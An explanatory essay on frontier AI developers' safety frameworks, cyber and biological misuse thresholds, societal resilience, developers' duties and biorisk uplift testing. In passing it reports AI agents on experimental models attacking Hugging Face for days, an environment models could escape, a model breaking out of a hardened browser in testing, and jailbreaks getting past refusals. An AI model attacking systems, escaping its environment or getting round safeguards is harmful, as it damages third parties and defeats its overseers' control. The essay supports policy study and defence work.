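# How AI developers help society prepare for AI and manage biological and cyber misuse

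## What preparing society for AI involves

Preparing society for AI means helping hospitals, governments, companies and public services cope with what AI models can do, whoever uses them. Suppose a hospital keeps its patient records on software with a flaw nobody has noticed. The hospital's security team can use a capable AI model to find and repair the flaw, but a criminal gang can use the same model to find it, lock up the records and demand a ransom. The outcome then depends on whether the hospital repairs the flaw before the gang exploits it. Hospitals often start at a disadvantage. Anthropic (2026), which builds such models, counts regional hospitals among the operators that lack the resources to defend themselves.

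The case stopped being hypothetical in April 2026, when Anthropic's model Claude Mythos proved able to find and exploit weaknesses in the software behind power grids, financial networks and hospital systems. Anthropic gave selected companies and government agencies early access so they could repair their systems before anyone else had the model. *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment*, by the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, calls this an ad hoc success because it depended on one company's choice rather than a lasting arrangement. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, now do a fair amount of this kind of work, though whether they have a duty to do it is disputed.

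A vulnerability is a flaw in software, an exploit is a working method of attacking through that flaw, and a patch is the change that repairs it. Knowledge or a tool is dual use when it can be used for both help and harm, like the hospital's model. Biological knowledge can also be dual use. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) notes that the abilities that lead to discoveries and cures can also make it easier to create a weapon.

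Uplift is a more useful measure of danger than dual use, since even a library is dual use. Uplift is how much better someone does at a harmful task with a model than with other available means. A model that repeats a textbook gives almost none, but one that can tell a beginner why an experiment keeps failing may give a good deal. The amount also depends on the baseline. OpenAI uses the tools of 2021, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses, for one of its biological thresholds, a world with only the best models of 2023. The baseline date needs to be fixed because each new model would add only a little uplift over last month's models, and the total could rise a long way without any single release looking alarming.

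A safeguard is any measure that stops, detects or limits harmful use of a model. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, use smaller automated systems to screen inputs and outputs, and monitor accounts for signs of abuse. Jailbreaks are inputs that get a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. Some simply present a harmful request as fiction. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that its model Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of hacking jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. That still leaves about one request in twelve for the other safeguards to catch.

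Those layers exist only while the developer runs the model on computers it controls. Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters, the numbers that make it work. A user who has them can train away the model's refusals and run it where the developer can't monitor it, and the developer can't take the model back.

### How a safety framework works

Most frontier developers write down in advance what they will do about dangerous abilities. METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do on their own, introduced the idea in 2023, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares twelve such policies. Typically, the developer names a danger, sets a capability threshold (the level of dangerous ability that triggers stronger protections), tests each new model against the threshold, applies the protections if the model reaches it, and then decides whether to release the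 model.

OpenAI's framework, whose current version dates from April 2025, includes a danger on its main list only if it meets five criteria. There must be a plausible way for the model to lead to the harm, and a way to measure the ability involved. The harm must be severe, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. It must not have been possible with the tools available in 2021. It must also be either immediate or impossible to remedy. Three areas meet these criteria: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research. In each area, a model reaches the "High" threshold if it significantly increases an existing danger, and OpenAI must then have safeguards in place before release. It reaches the "Critical" threshold if it creates a new kind of danger, in which case OpenAI needs safeguards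 while it is still developing the model.

Astra went through the whole sequence in the summer of 2026. A model is Critical for cybersecurity if, without human help, it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and build working exploits for them, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such systems when given only a general goal. On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule this out for Astra. It paused any internal work on the model that did not meet tighter security rules and delayed parts of the development and release while it strengthened the safeguards. In a later test, Astra built a chain of exploits that broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the computer underneath. On September 1, OpenAI rated Astra Critical, the first model it had placed at that level, and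 judged the new safeguards good enough for release. At first, it gave only a small group of testers access to the most advanced hacking abilities.

The episode also exposed a gap in the written policy. For a Critical model, the 2025 text requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified safeguards of a matching standard, but it doesn't say what those safeguards are. OpenAI worked them out in the weeks when it needed them. It promised to revise the framework in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), but the old levels were still in use in November. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that both GPT-6.2 models were rated Critical for cybersecurity and High for biology and chemistry.

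Anthropic's policy, at version 3.4 since July 8, 2026, has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. They address the threats Anthropic calls CB-1, help for people with basic training to make known weapons, and CB-2, help for skilled teams to make novel ones. Two more thresholds cover AI systems in a position to commit sabotage and AI systems that automate research. None of the four thresholds covers hacking, which is odd because Anthropic's own proposals to governments include offensive cyber operations among four risks that every large developer should have to test for.

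The bigger change in Anthropic's policy is in what it promises. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, the first version committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level. Since February 2026 Anthropic has kept two lists, one of what it plans to do regardless of its competitors and one of what it thinks the whole industry should do. It does not promise to meet the industry list if its competitors don't. Anthropic argues that if one careful developer stopped while the others went on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It may well be right about the incentives, but some of its stronger commitments now apply only when it is confident that its competitors are doing the same, and outsiders will struggle to tell when that is so. To compensate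 in part, Anthropic now publishes periodic risk reports across all its models, in addition to system cards, which developers issue at release to describe the tests of a single model.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation, and risks from AI that automates AI research or acts against its developers' intentions. Google DeepMind sets an alert threshold below each "Critical Capability Level" so that it is warned before a model can cross that level between two rounds of full testing. The April 2026 version adds lower "Tracked" levels for some of these risks. When deciding whether to release a model, the company also considers what is already on the market, reasoning that its release adds little risk if other public models are as capable and have few protections. This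 reasoning is hard to fault for a single release, but if every developer follows it, the least protected model sets the standard for the rest.

In all three companies the people who want to release the model also have the last word on whether it is safe enough, which is why outside testers matter. Several appear repeatedly in this field:

- METR, besides introducing the idea of safety frameworks, is one of four outside assessors in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, a pilot that places them within the company.
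- SecureBio tests models for biological dangers. For SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) its staff had access three weeks before launch and found a weakness in the model's own refusals, which OpenAI then fixed.
- Epoch AI is a research group that tracks how fast AI abilities and computing power are growing.
- The UK AI Security Institute is a government body that tests frontier models; its evaluations appear in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).
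- The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, in the US Commerce Department, is its American counterpart.

### Inside the product and outside it

Testing, blocking and access control govern what one company's models will do and for whom. Under trusted access, a developer gives vetted users a model with fewer restrictions than the public version, so that a hospital's security team, for example, can do work that would look suspicious from an unknown user.

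Anthropic sells one underlying model as Claude Fable, which is open to the public and carries the full restrictions, and as Claude Mythos, which only vetted organisations can use. Because the underlying model is the same, a good enough jailbreak of Fable would give a stranger much of what Mythos can do. Fable went public two months after Mythos first appeared, and US officials worried about that risk. According to SecureBio, the Commerce Department reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes to bar foreign nationals from the model, and the company withdrew it worldwide. The department later lifted its restrictions, and public access resumed.

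Even when such controls work well, they cover only the company's own models. A gang that can't get help from Fable can try another developer's model or download an open-weight one. Google DeepMind acknowledges in its framework that some protections reduce the risk to society only if all relevant developers provide them.

Work outside the product does not have this limit. Once the hospital has patched its records system, that flaw is closed to every model, including those that do not exist yet. The usual name for the aim is societal resilience, society's ability to prevent, withstand and recover from harm, whichever model or actor causes it. Anthropic divides its Advanced AI Framework, a set of proposals to governments from June 2026, along this line. Part one consists of obligations on developers. Part two consists of public investments, among them:

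- money to maintain and audit the open-source software on which critical infrastructure runs
- engineers for water utilities, school districts and regional hospitals that cannot hire their own
- disease surveillance that can pick up a pathogen nobody was looking for
- stocks of reusable respirators for essential workers
- live drills of emergency plans, and guidance for officials when models reach new levels of ability

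Many of these measures would be worth paying for even if AI stopped improving tomorrow. Disease surveillance catches natural outbreaks, and software patches keep out criminals who have no AI. But stockpiles and surveillance systems take years to build, while a developer can add a safeguard to its model in weeks. No company controls the result, either. Anthropic can report a flaw to a hospital's software supplier, but it cannot make the hospital install the patch.

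The two kinds of work sometimes overlap. Anthropic was deciding who could use its own product when it gave defenders early access to Mythos, but the software flaws they fixed stay fixed no matter which developer's model an attacker uses.

### Why biology and hacking come first

AI may harm society in many other ways, and the frameworks list several of them. Biology and hacking get most of the practical attention, partly because the possible damage is so large and partly because, as Anthropic says, the protective measures against them are the clearest and most tractable. Public health agencies and security teams existed long before frontier AI, but nothing comparable exists yet for AI systems that escape their developers' control. Anthropic describes the agenda for that threat as less mature.

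A cyberattack can take place entirely on computers. A model can find the vulnerability, write the exploit and operate the tools that carry it out, so it can cause harm almost immediately. A biological attack also requires physical work. Someone has to obtain materials, get access to equipment and make the procedures succeed in a laboratory, where much can go wrong that written instructions don't cover.

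Testers can have a model attack real software in a closed environment and see whether it breaks in. During one of OpenAI's tests, Astra used two previously unknown flaws, which the company began reporting to the software's maintainers. Nobody can run the equivalent test with a pathogen. Evaluators instead measure parts of the task, such as whether a model gives good advice on a failed experiment, and then debate what the results together show about its ability to help with the whole task. SecureBio expects dangerous biological ability to emerge along a spectrum of uplift, with no single clear threshold.

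The physical steps in a biological attack give defenders more places to intervene, for instance when a customer orders DNA, but this advantage disappears once the attack has begun. A released agent copies itself, spreads from person to person and evolves, so a small release can grow into a large one with no further effort by the attacker, and the agent can adapt to countermeasures. Vaccines also take longer to deploy than software patches, which can reach millions of machines in a day if their owners install them, because a vaccine has to be developed, tested, manufactured and then given to each person individually.

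Laboratory work may not always be an obstacle to biological attacks. One of the conditions for OpenAI's Critical biological threshold is a model that, when connected to the right equipment, carries out the whole process of making a dangerous biological agent without human intervention. Such a model would remove one difference between biological attacks and cyberattacks, which is that biological attacks require people with laboratory skills.

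## Why developers might owe this, and the objections

A hospital is responsible for its own records system, but people disagree about whether a company whose model can break into that system owes the hospital anything. The argument that it does rests on five premises, which its supporters often conflate. The premises support four different duties: to warn others about what a model can do, help them defend themselves, pay for defences, and wait until the defences are ready.

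| Premise | Duty it mainly supports | Who else it would bind |
|---|---|---|
| Developers create the capability | To wait, and to pay for damage | Few others |
| They see it months before anyone else | To warn | Outside testers with early access |
| They have the models and money to act on it | To help | Governments and large technology companies |
| They profit from it | To pay | Investors, chipmakers and cloud providers |
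| Their safeguards don't cover rivals' or open-weight models | To help outside their own products | Every other developer |

The main argument is that developers create the danger. People generally think that whoever creates a risk for others should reduce it or bear its costs, which is why a chemical plant, rather than its neighbours, pays to contain its chemicals. By the same reasoning, a company that has trained a model that can break into hospitals' computer systems should hold it back while hospitals repair those systems, and should pay for part of the repair. However, several companies are developing similar models. If a rival would have trained an equally capable model three months later, the first company has brought the danger forward by three months. That is less serious than causing it outright, but three months is still a long time for a hospital with unpatched software to be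 exposed.

Developers know what their models can do before anyone else does, which supports a duty to warn. Nobody outside Anthropic could prepare for Mythos until the company told others what it could do, and giving a warning is a much smaller burden than delaying a release. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, explicitly accepts this duty in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He thinks his role requires him to stay open about the risks, and he sees the public worry that follows as democratic accountability working properly.

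However, a developer can know months ahead what a model is able to do and still be unaware of what it is doing. In July 2026, hundreds of agents running on experimental OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts open AI models, for about two and a half days. According to the Attorney General of California's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later.

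The duty to help doesn't depend on blame. A doctor on a plane should help a passenger who collapses, even though the doctor didn't cause it, and developers similarly have the means to help. Governments have more money, but a developer's new model temporarily sets it apart. Between the end of training and the public release, the developer has one of the best tools in existence for finding flaws and decides who else can use it.

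Profit is a weaker basis for a duty to pay than it looks. In January 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity* (Kahn, 2026) described Anthropic and most other companies that only build AI models as hugely unprofitable. But founders can become rich long before their company makes a profit. Anthropic's co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their wealth, so for now that duty may fall more on the owners than on the company.

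A developer's safeguards cover only its own models, and open-weight models follow the leaders within months. This doesn't by itself create a duty to help society prepare, but it shows where help is needed. It also weakens the case for waiting, because a company that waits alone delays only its own model. People who cite rivals to argue for preparation can therefore also cite them to argue against a slowdown.

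### How the idea developed

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote fairly convincing paragraphs, but withheld the full version because it feared people would use it to mass-produce fake news and spam. It published a small version first, then larger ones over the following months, and released the full model in November. In *Our principles* (2026), Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, calls the worry misplaced but says the episode led the company to iterative deployment, which means releasing steadily more capable models so that society can get used to each one. This partly reversed the reasoning of 2019, when OpenAI held a model back to give society time, because people now learn to cope with a model by having access to it.

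By 2023 OpenAI was making a general argument for the practice. It said a gradual transition to very capable AI would give people, policymakers and institutions time to understand the technology, adapt the economy and pass regulation while the stakes were still fairly low. It would also reduce the number of decisions that society had to get right the first time. OpenAI added that slowing down might be important to give society time to adapt, even if the technical safety problems didn't require it. Its argument therefore included a duty to wait from early on, for the same reason it gave for releasing models gradually. The argument works only if institutions adapt between one model and the next. A hospital that replaces its software every ten years, for example, would benefit little from six months' warning of an attack.

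Altman's principles of April 2026 went beyond giving society time and included helping it use that time. "No AI lab can ensure a good future alone," he wrote. His examples were defences that work against any pathogen, including new ones, and using capable models to secure open-source software and critical infrastructure. He expects periods when OpenAI will have to work with governments and other developers on serious problems before continuing. He can also imagine having to give users less freedom in exchange for more resilience.

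Wojciech Zaremba, one of OpenAI's founders, recalls in *Resilience in the age of AI* that the company's early team thought a good outcome depended mainly on alignment, the technical problem of making models do what people intend. In the piece, which comes from the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, he now calls alignment "only one part of the puzzle". He compares AI with fire, which burned down cities until people developed fire-resistant materials, hydrants, fire departments and building codes. He also compares it with electricity, which killed workers and bystanders before there were insulated wires, circuit breakers, an electrical code and independent testing bodies such as Underwriters Laboratories.

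The comparison is good evidence that safety takes more than a safe product, but weaker evidence about who has to provide the rest. Cities paid for fire departments, and nobody expected the inventors of electric lighting to write the building codes. Most of these protections also came after many people had died. Zaremba writes that resilience to fire took millennia and resilience to electricity took decades, but AI leaves only years. If he is right, that is a reason for developers to start the work early, because other institutions are too slow, though it could equally be a reason for developers to slow down.

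Amodei's January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, was mostly about warnings and giving. As Kahn reports, Amodei thinks that wealthy people have an obligation to help society cope with the economic effects, and that AI companies should steer customers towards doing more with the same staff. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, written after Mythos had appeared, he explained why Anthropic had long asked governments for little more than transparency. His reason was that nobody knew in 2023 and 2024 what form the dangers would take, so detailed rules would probably have missed them. He now thinks the dangers are clear enough for binding rules, and worries that governments are at least a year behind. In September he called for companies to "pace the frontier", meaning to slow the development of the most capable models. Altman agreed in a public reply, quoted in *Pacing the frontier*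 (Reece, 2026).

### Avoiding, defending and remedying

Academic researchers had a more exact version of the idea by 2024. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, divide the path from a model to a disaster into five steps. Someone develops a capability, it becomes available to users, someone uses it in a way that could do harm, the use causes an initial harm, and the initial harm leads to a wider impact. Safeguards and access limits act on the first two steps. The authors call measures at the last three steps adaptation, which reduces the harm while taking as given what AI exists and who has it. They divide adaptation into three categories, and one of their own examples, a terrorist cyberattack on critical infrastructure, shows how they differ:

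- **Avoidance** makes the harmful use more difficult or more costly. Countries can agree to track and prosecute the attackers together, for example.
- **Defence** accepts that someone will attack and tries to make the attack fail. Defenders can use AI to find and patch flaws, and warn each other about intrusions.
- **Remedy** accepts that some attacks will succeed and limits the damage. Hospitals can keep backup power, cities can rehearse restarting the grid, and governments can compensate the victims.

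Bernardi and colleagues give three reasons why limits on the AI itself won't be enough. First, models of a given ability get cheaper to train. Training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 large language model, took at least $4.6 million of computing, and two years later the company Mosaic offered the same performance for a tenth of the price. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more computing power than GPT-3. A government trying to control every model at a fixed level of ability would have to supervise more and more people, eventually perhaps including private individuals. Second, safeguards fail, and thieves can steal the model. Third, restrictions block good uses along with bad ones. A model that knows no virology is less useful to a terrorist, but also to a student or a vaccine researcher.

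In a shorter version for general readers, *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi uses road safety as an example. Road deaths rose with the number of cars, then began to fall around 1970 even though the number of cars kept growing. Speed limits, safety campaigns and changing attitudes to drink-driving all helped, and so did seatbelts, airbags and crumple zones. Those last three had to come from carmakers, who in many cases added them because the law required it.

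Bernardi and colleagues give AI developers a fairly modest role. They say developers should test models before release together with governments and outside experts, report their plans and the risks, and release models in stages so that others have time to adapt. Most of their other recommendations are for governments. These include giving companies incentives to provide AI for defence, so they evidently don't rely on companies' sense of duty for this.

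Their definition also can't settle whether a company should build the next model, because adaptation takes the existence and spread of AI as given. They present adaptation as an addition to limits on development, just as countries both cut emissions and build flood defences. An oil company that paid for flood defences while drilling more wells would get some credit for the defences, but people would still question the drilling.

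### Whether developers should stop instead

Yoshua Bengio (2026), in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, put that question to the companies' staff in October. Bengio's research laid some of the foundations of modern AI, and he admits that for years he avoided thinking about the harm it could do. He thinks safety work inside the companies does too little to slow a dangerous race, partly because it can conflict with releasing the next model. He also rejects the usual reasons for carrying on, that China must not get there first and that each American company trusts only itself. He thinks no company or country is ready to build such systems safely.

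A month earlier Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, had resigned over the possibility that AI could cause human extinction. *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes the surge of public attention that followed. People had left AI companies with similar warnings before, but this time important staff who were staying at Anthropic publicly agreed, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026). Coxon told *Time* that many colleagues had accepted the race as a fact and were just trying to make their own work as safe as they could. Developers reason in much the same way when they say they must help society prepare because rivals will build dangerous models anyway.

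Preparation would be necessary even if every company stopped development tomorrow, because capable models are already in circulation. Bengio doesn't argue against this. He also concedes that there are real reasons to stay at a frontier company, including its information and resources. (His letter is partly a recruiting appeal for LawZero, the nonprofit he founded to build safer AI, though that hardly affects the argument.) He opposes preparation as a substitute for slowing down, and he seems to be right. A company that lends one model to defenders gives them more time to prepare, but it reduces that time if it also speeds up work on the next model.

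The companies' leaders now say they accept this, and some evidence suggests they mean it. By late September OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models, and Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Amodei disclosed a delay at Anthropic in November. His new essay, a sequel to the one from September, proposed a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, according to the outline in Mowshowitz (2026), *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. But earlier in November a group concluded that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as fast as the year before, according to ABC News (2026), in *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says*. A company can pause one training run and still develop AI faster overall, and the overall pace is what matters to a hospital.

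### Warnings that help the companies

When a company warns that its product is dangerously powerful, the warning also advertises the product. In September 2026 the Associated Press asked what Anthropic and OpenAI stood to gain from their warnings, in a report carried by ABC News, *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026). The experts, analysts and former government evaluators it interviewed thought the companies were seeking public favour and trying to set the terms of their own safety rules. The American midterm elections were in November, and both companies needed investors before they listed their shares. Kahn had made a similar point in January, when he called Amodei's essay partly a long marketing message. Businesses like models that are reliable and easy to control, so Anthropic's reputation for safety helps it sell its models. He added that this didn't make Amodei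 insincere.

Anthropic answered that it had been asking for regulation for years, and OpenAI pointed to its pause in training. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, dismisses the talk of a slowdown as fearmongering, and Trump has called the talk of risks to humanity a hoax. But a company's warning can be true even if the company stands to gain from it. People outside the company can check whether a model finds flaws in real software, and a patch for a real flaw is useful whatever the company's motive for reporting it. Warnings that nobody outside the company can check deserve more suspicion, especially if they come with a request for particular rules.

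Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, told the Associated Press that talk of human extinction draws attention away from existing harms, such as the use of AI in weapons that kill people. The article also lists surveillance, the environmental impact of data centres and hacking by the companies' own systems among the subjects the companies would rather avoid. This objection is stronger than the one about marketing, because it concerns what the companies leave out. If developers have a duty to warn because they know things first, the duty covers embarrassing facts as well as impressive ones. In October, after several incidents of hacking by AI systems, Bengio, fellow AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and about 400 other scientists signed an open letter calling for an international regulator. Nichols (2026) reports in *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for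 international AI regulator* that they also want AI breaches made public.

### Who gave them the authority?

One objection is that the more a developer does for society, the more public decisions it makes without having been elected to make them. When Anthropic gave selected organisations early access to Mythos, it decided which hospitals and banks would get the first chance to repair their systems, and so in effect set priorities for national security. The OpenAI Foundation also decided for itself to work first on biology, cybersecurity, model safety, and the effects of AI on young people. These choices are sensible, but a legislature might have made others.

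Developers partly share the worry. Altman's first principle is that AI companies shouldn't make the key decisions about AI by themselves, and that democratic processes should play a part. Amodei recalls the East India Company, which took on some of the powers of a state, and writes that neither governments nor companies can safely have full control of AI. He proposes regulation and more separation of power inside the companies, and points to Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body meant to hold the company to its mission. But acknowledging this problem doesn't solve it. When OpenAI decided in September to scrap a model called Astra 6.1, the journalist Jasper Jackson wrote in *Transformer* that the decision seemed good, but that OpenAI shouldn't be the one to make it.

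How serious this objection is depends on the duty. A company needs no public authority to tell a hospital about a security flaw, and the hospital can ignore the advice. Paying for work that others direct is nearly as harmless. But choosing who gets a powerful model first is an exercise of power, and so is writing the rules that public bodies will follow. Refusing to help wouldn't return that power to the public, since a developer that gives nobody early access has also made a choice. It would be better for governments to make these choices, which they can do only if developers tell them about the model early enough.

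### Duties without enforcement

Competition weakens voluntary commitments, and companies drop the expensive ones first. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) argues that competition pushes every frontier company to spend too little on safety, because falling behind is too damaging. He doesn't regard this as one company's failing. He thinks it is partly luck that Anthropic hasn't had an incident as severe as the attack on Hugging Face.

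OpenAI's own history supports his view. When it argued for a gradual transition in 2023, the company gave several reasons to trust it, including a cap on shareholders' earnings that would give it less reason to release something catastrophic for money. It dropped the cap when it restructured in 2025 and replaced it with ordinary shares. Anthropic has also dropped its promise to pause if its protections were inadequate, at least in its original form, and like OpenAI it did so once the commitment conflicted with its commercial interests.

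Commitments that cost companies less survive competition better, and competition sometimes spreads them. When Amodei committed Anthropic in September to giving independent evaluators the same kind of access as employees, Altman called it a great idea and said OpenAI would do the same. OpenAI had its first outside assessors in place two months later. Commitments to warn and help can survive too, since giving defenders early access also wins customers and goodwill. A duty to wait probably needs a law, or at least an agreement that others can verify, because a company that waits loses money to those that don't.

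### If AI is an ordinary technology

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that AI calls for emergency measures. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they argue that AI will change society over decades, as electricity did. New methods can appear quickly, but organisations are slow to change how they work, especially where mistakes are dangerous. They conclude that societies have time to adapt with existing tools, such as regulators, courts, insurance and security practice. They also think that a model is often the wrong place to stop misuse. A model asked for a persuasive email has no information about whether it is for advertising or fraud, so the main protection has to come from spam filters, browsers and trained staff.

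This puts them closer to the supporters of preparation than the title suggests. They too want governments to invest in resilience, and they prefer it to keeping AI in a few hands. They disagree with those supporters about how urgent preparation is and whether AI companies should have a special role in it. Carmakers test their cars, report defects and pay for damage, but they aren't expected to run the hospitals that treat crash victims. If AI should be held to the same standard as ordinary industries, developers have to warn of dangers and pay for the harm they cause, and the state is responsible for wider preparation. Amodei himself thinks cars, aircraft and drugs are the best comparison for AI at present.

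Slow adoption isn't very reassuring in cybersecurity, however. A hospital may need a year to test and install new software, but a criminal gang doesn't have to satisfy procurement rules or a regulator and can use a new model the day it comes out. The slower institutions are, the longer attackers keep this head start. The events of 2026 are evidence against the view that there is plenty of time, at least for hacking. They are weaker evidence about AI's effects on employment or government, where the harm would depend on slow organisations adopting AI.

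### The lawsuit of November 2026

On November 12, 2026, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco, using the companies' own warnings as evidence against them. The nonprofits are the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, the Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reports that they want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models. They sued under California's unfair competition law, alleging that the companies endanger public health and interfere with other people's property, including computer systems. A private plaintiff under that law must have lost money or property, so the nonprofits say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threat.

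Much of the opening of the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) quotes the defendants. Altman said in 2015 that AI would probably lead to the end of the world, but that in the meantime "there will be great companies created." Amodei put the chance of things going very badly at about 25%. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, acknowledged concerns about cybersecurity and biological risk. The plaintiffs also cite a document Anthropic filed before selling shares to the public, in which it warned that a catastrophic AI incident might be too large for the whole insurance industry to cover. This weakens Zaremba's comparison with electricity, because the insurers who helped set up Underwriters Laboratories had to pay for electrical fires, and insurers have less reason to pay for testing a risk they can't cover.

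The quotations are good evidence that the companies knew of the dangers, but much weaker evidence that a particular model will cause a catastrophe. Altman's remark predates all the models in question. The recent incidents, such as the attack on Hugging Face, are stronger evidence, and California's attorney general has sued OpenAI over that attack under the same law. The nonprofits are asking for much more than he is. His case concerns specific decisions, above all OpenAI's use of an environment that models could escape from to test ones it knew were dangerous. A court can rule on those decisions without deciding whether anyone should build advanced AI.

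Whatever the judge decides, the case makes it riskier for companies to speak frankly. Lawyers who have read the complaint have a reason to advise chief executives against publishing estimates of how likely a disaster is. Companies that sell shares to the public must still tell investors about serious risks, so some warnings will continue. But those disclosures won't include the details a hospital needs, such as which software to patch.

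## Testing whether a model helps make biological weapons

A test for biological danger has to measure what a person and a model can do together, because a person still has to do the laboratory work. Testers must decide whom to test, what that person could have done without the model, and how to measure the difference without making anything dangerous. These decisions affect the result a lot. For example, the same model can greatly help an experienced virologist but be nearly useless to a beginner, who can't tell which of its suggestions are wrong.

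### Beginners and expert teams

Whether a model helps beginners matters because there are so many of them. Anthropic's CB-1 threshold describes a model that can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain, and then use, chemical or biological weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage. Similarly, a model reaches OpenAI's High threshold for biology and chemistry if it can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat.

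Expert teams are much rarer, but they might create something worse than any known weapon. Anthropic covers them under CB-2 and OpenAI covers them under Critical. A model reaches Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can run the whole process itself on laboratory equipment.

Test results now have little effect on how Anthropic treats CB-1. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) explains that the company put stronger protections on Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people who have basic science training make biological weapons. By June 2026, Anthropic was treating a leading model as having CB-1 abilities unless it found compelling evidence against this. Most of the remaining uncertainty is about CB-2, where the wording of the threshold matters as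 much as the tests.

### From helping experts to replacing them

Until May 2026, a model reached CB-2 if it could significantly help a threat actor, such as a moderately resourced team with expert support, make and use weapons far more damaging than COVID-19. Anthropic admitted in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April, that if this criterion is read literally, Mythos Preview and many other models already gave "significant help", because they made such threat actors more productive in general.

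Anthropic changed the wording of its CB-2 threshold on May 26. Under the current text, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), a model reaches CB-2 if it can "functionally substitute" for the scarce human expertise that is now the main barrier to developing new weapons. With the model, a well-resourced team, such as one with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes, could take a weapon from design to use without recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. The weapon must have the potential to do at least about as much harm as COVID-19.

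With this change, the threshold covers less destructive weapons but requires the model to contribute more. If a team already has its specialist, a model that only makes the team faster doesn't reach CB-2, however much time it saves.

The difference mattered within weeks, when Anthropic assessed Claude Mythos 5 in June. It judged that the model could probably speed up well-resourced expert teams working on new biological weapons and materially increase their chances of success. It also judged that the model fell short of CB-2, though this was "much less clear" than for earlier models. It is hard to see how such a model would not give significant help in the old sense. Anthropic had said in April that it would probably revise the threshold, and it restricted advanced biology in the public version of Mythos 5 despite its verdict. Still, anyone who compares only the verdicts on successive models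 will miss that the threshold changed between them.

### What to compare the model with

Uplift is the difference a model makes to what people can do, so a trial needs a control group that works without the model. The companies' policies use 2021 or 2023 as the baseline year, but researchers can't recreate the internet of those years for volunteers. Instead, they usually give the control group today's internet and block every AI tool, including the AI summaries in search engines.

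Some trials use another model as the comparison. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small written trial that compared the help novices got from Beam, a model awaiting launch, with the help they could get from Kimi K3, a Chinese model. This is a sensible way to estimate how much releasing Beam would increase the danger. But if both models helped a great deal, their results would be about equal, and the comparison alone would not show how much they helped. The difference in the Beam trial wasn't statistically significant, and the small sample included a large outlier. Beam's developers conclude that neither model gives novices material uplift, but a trial like this can't support that conclusion.

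Testers also have to choose which version of the model to use. Anthropic mostly uses a "helpful-only" version, with the safeguards removed, to estimate what someone could get with a very good jailbreak or a stolen copy. Even this version occasionally refused dangerous biology tasks or did them badly in tests of Mythos 5 and its successor, Mythos 5.1. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 says this happened on a small fraction of tasks and probably didn't affect the conclusions.

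### Question sets

Sets of questions with known answers are the cheapest tests. The best known in this field is SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, in which test-takers work out what went wrong in a laboratory experiment. The questions often include a picture and are meant to be impossible to answer by searching the internet. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025), an analysis for Epoch AI, reports that expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions from their own specialities. The leading model in the original study scored 43.8%, according to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field.

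Ho and Berg consider this test much more informative than the other common ones, because it covers practical know-how that is hard to find in print. Some of the others resemble a science quiz. In another, the model has to find errors that the testers have planted in published procedures, although a real attacker could look up the correct version. Ho and Berg conclude that a low score on any of these tests is reassuring but a high score is ambiguous, because questions leave out so much of what makes the real work difficult.

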